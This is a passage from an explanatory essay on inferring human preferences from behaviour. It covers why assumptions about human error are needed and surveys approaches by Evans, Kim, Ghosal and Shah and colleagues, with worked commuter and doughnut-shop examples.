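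The theorem doesn't make it reasonable to believe that commuters seek out the roads they hate. Nearly everyone who uses the softmax rule assumes that β is positive, which rules out the second row of the table. But that assumption comes from what we already believe about people, not from the commuter's record. It also doesn't rule out the third row, which is harder to dismiss because people do overrate things.

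### Assuming which errors are possible

The most direct reply is to accept that assumptions are needed and choose plausible ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for softmax noise, false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. They inferred these errors together with the person's preferences.

A person may end up in a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café, even though another doughnut shop was closer to where they started. Suppose the person values a doughnut at 4 and the café at 9, and divides the value of a reward t minutes away by 1 + t. At the start, the café is five minutes away and worth 9/6 = 1.5, while the nearer doughnut shop is two minutes away and worth 4/3 ≈ 1.33, so they set off for the café. On the way they reach the door of the other doughnut shop, where a doughnut is worth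 4 and the café, still two minutes away, is worth only 3, so they go in. An observer who assumed steady preferences and random slips would infer that the person likes doughnuts and would have to treat the longer walk as a mistake. A program that allows for temptation can infer that the person preferred the café when they set out.

Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain such choices. Like the program, people often cited systematic errors as well as preferences. This shows that the program's assumptions match how people interpret one another, which is some reason to trust those assumptions, but it can't show that the interpretations are correct.

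Another option is to limit each demonstrator's losses, as Kim and colleagues do. Suppose we know that the commuter in the table of four accounts loses at most 0.5 per trip on average. This rules out the reversed account, which implies an average loss of 1.58. The accounts with values of (2, 1, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0) both imply a loss of 0.42, so they remain possible. The commuter might also value all roads equally. Kim and colleagues prove that several demonstrators who err in sufficiently different ways can narrow the possibilities further, even if none is close to optimal.

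### Learning from tasks with known rewards

Another reply is to study people's errors on tasks with known rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues did to calibrate β. Suppose the commuter agrees to treat the main road as worth 2 and the other roads as worth 0. An ordinary softmax chooser with β = 1 would take the main road 79% of the time, one with β = −1 would take it 6% of the time, one who chose by habit 24%, and one who overrated the motorway by 1.5 would take it 57% of the time. Given enough trips, this experiment would distinguish the four accounts.

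This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the assigned reward provides information that the commuter's ordinary behaviour doesn't. But as with calibrating β, the errors found this way may not be the ones the commuter makes when pursuing their own goals. Someone might judge traffic calmly in an experiment but still avoid the motorway when driving to an important meeting.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the errors without listing them in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan, then used it to infer rewards. One version learned from some tasks with known rewards. Another had no known rewards, so it started from a network trained to plan almost optimally, on the assumption that people are close to rational.

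Learning how people plan could lead to better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and using it in place of an exact planner lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. Chan and colleagues describe the overall benefit as very limited. Better networks might reduce that loss, but the method would still need either tasks with known rewards or an assumption about how rational people are.
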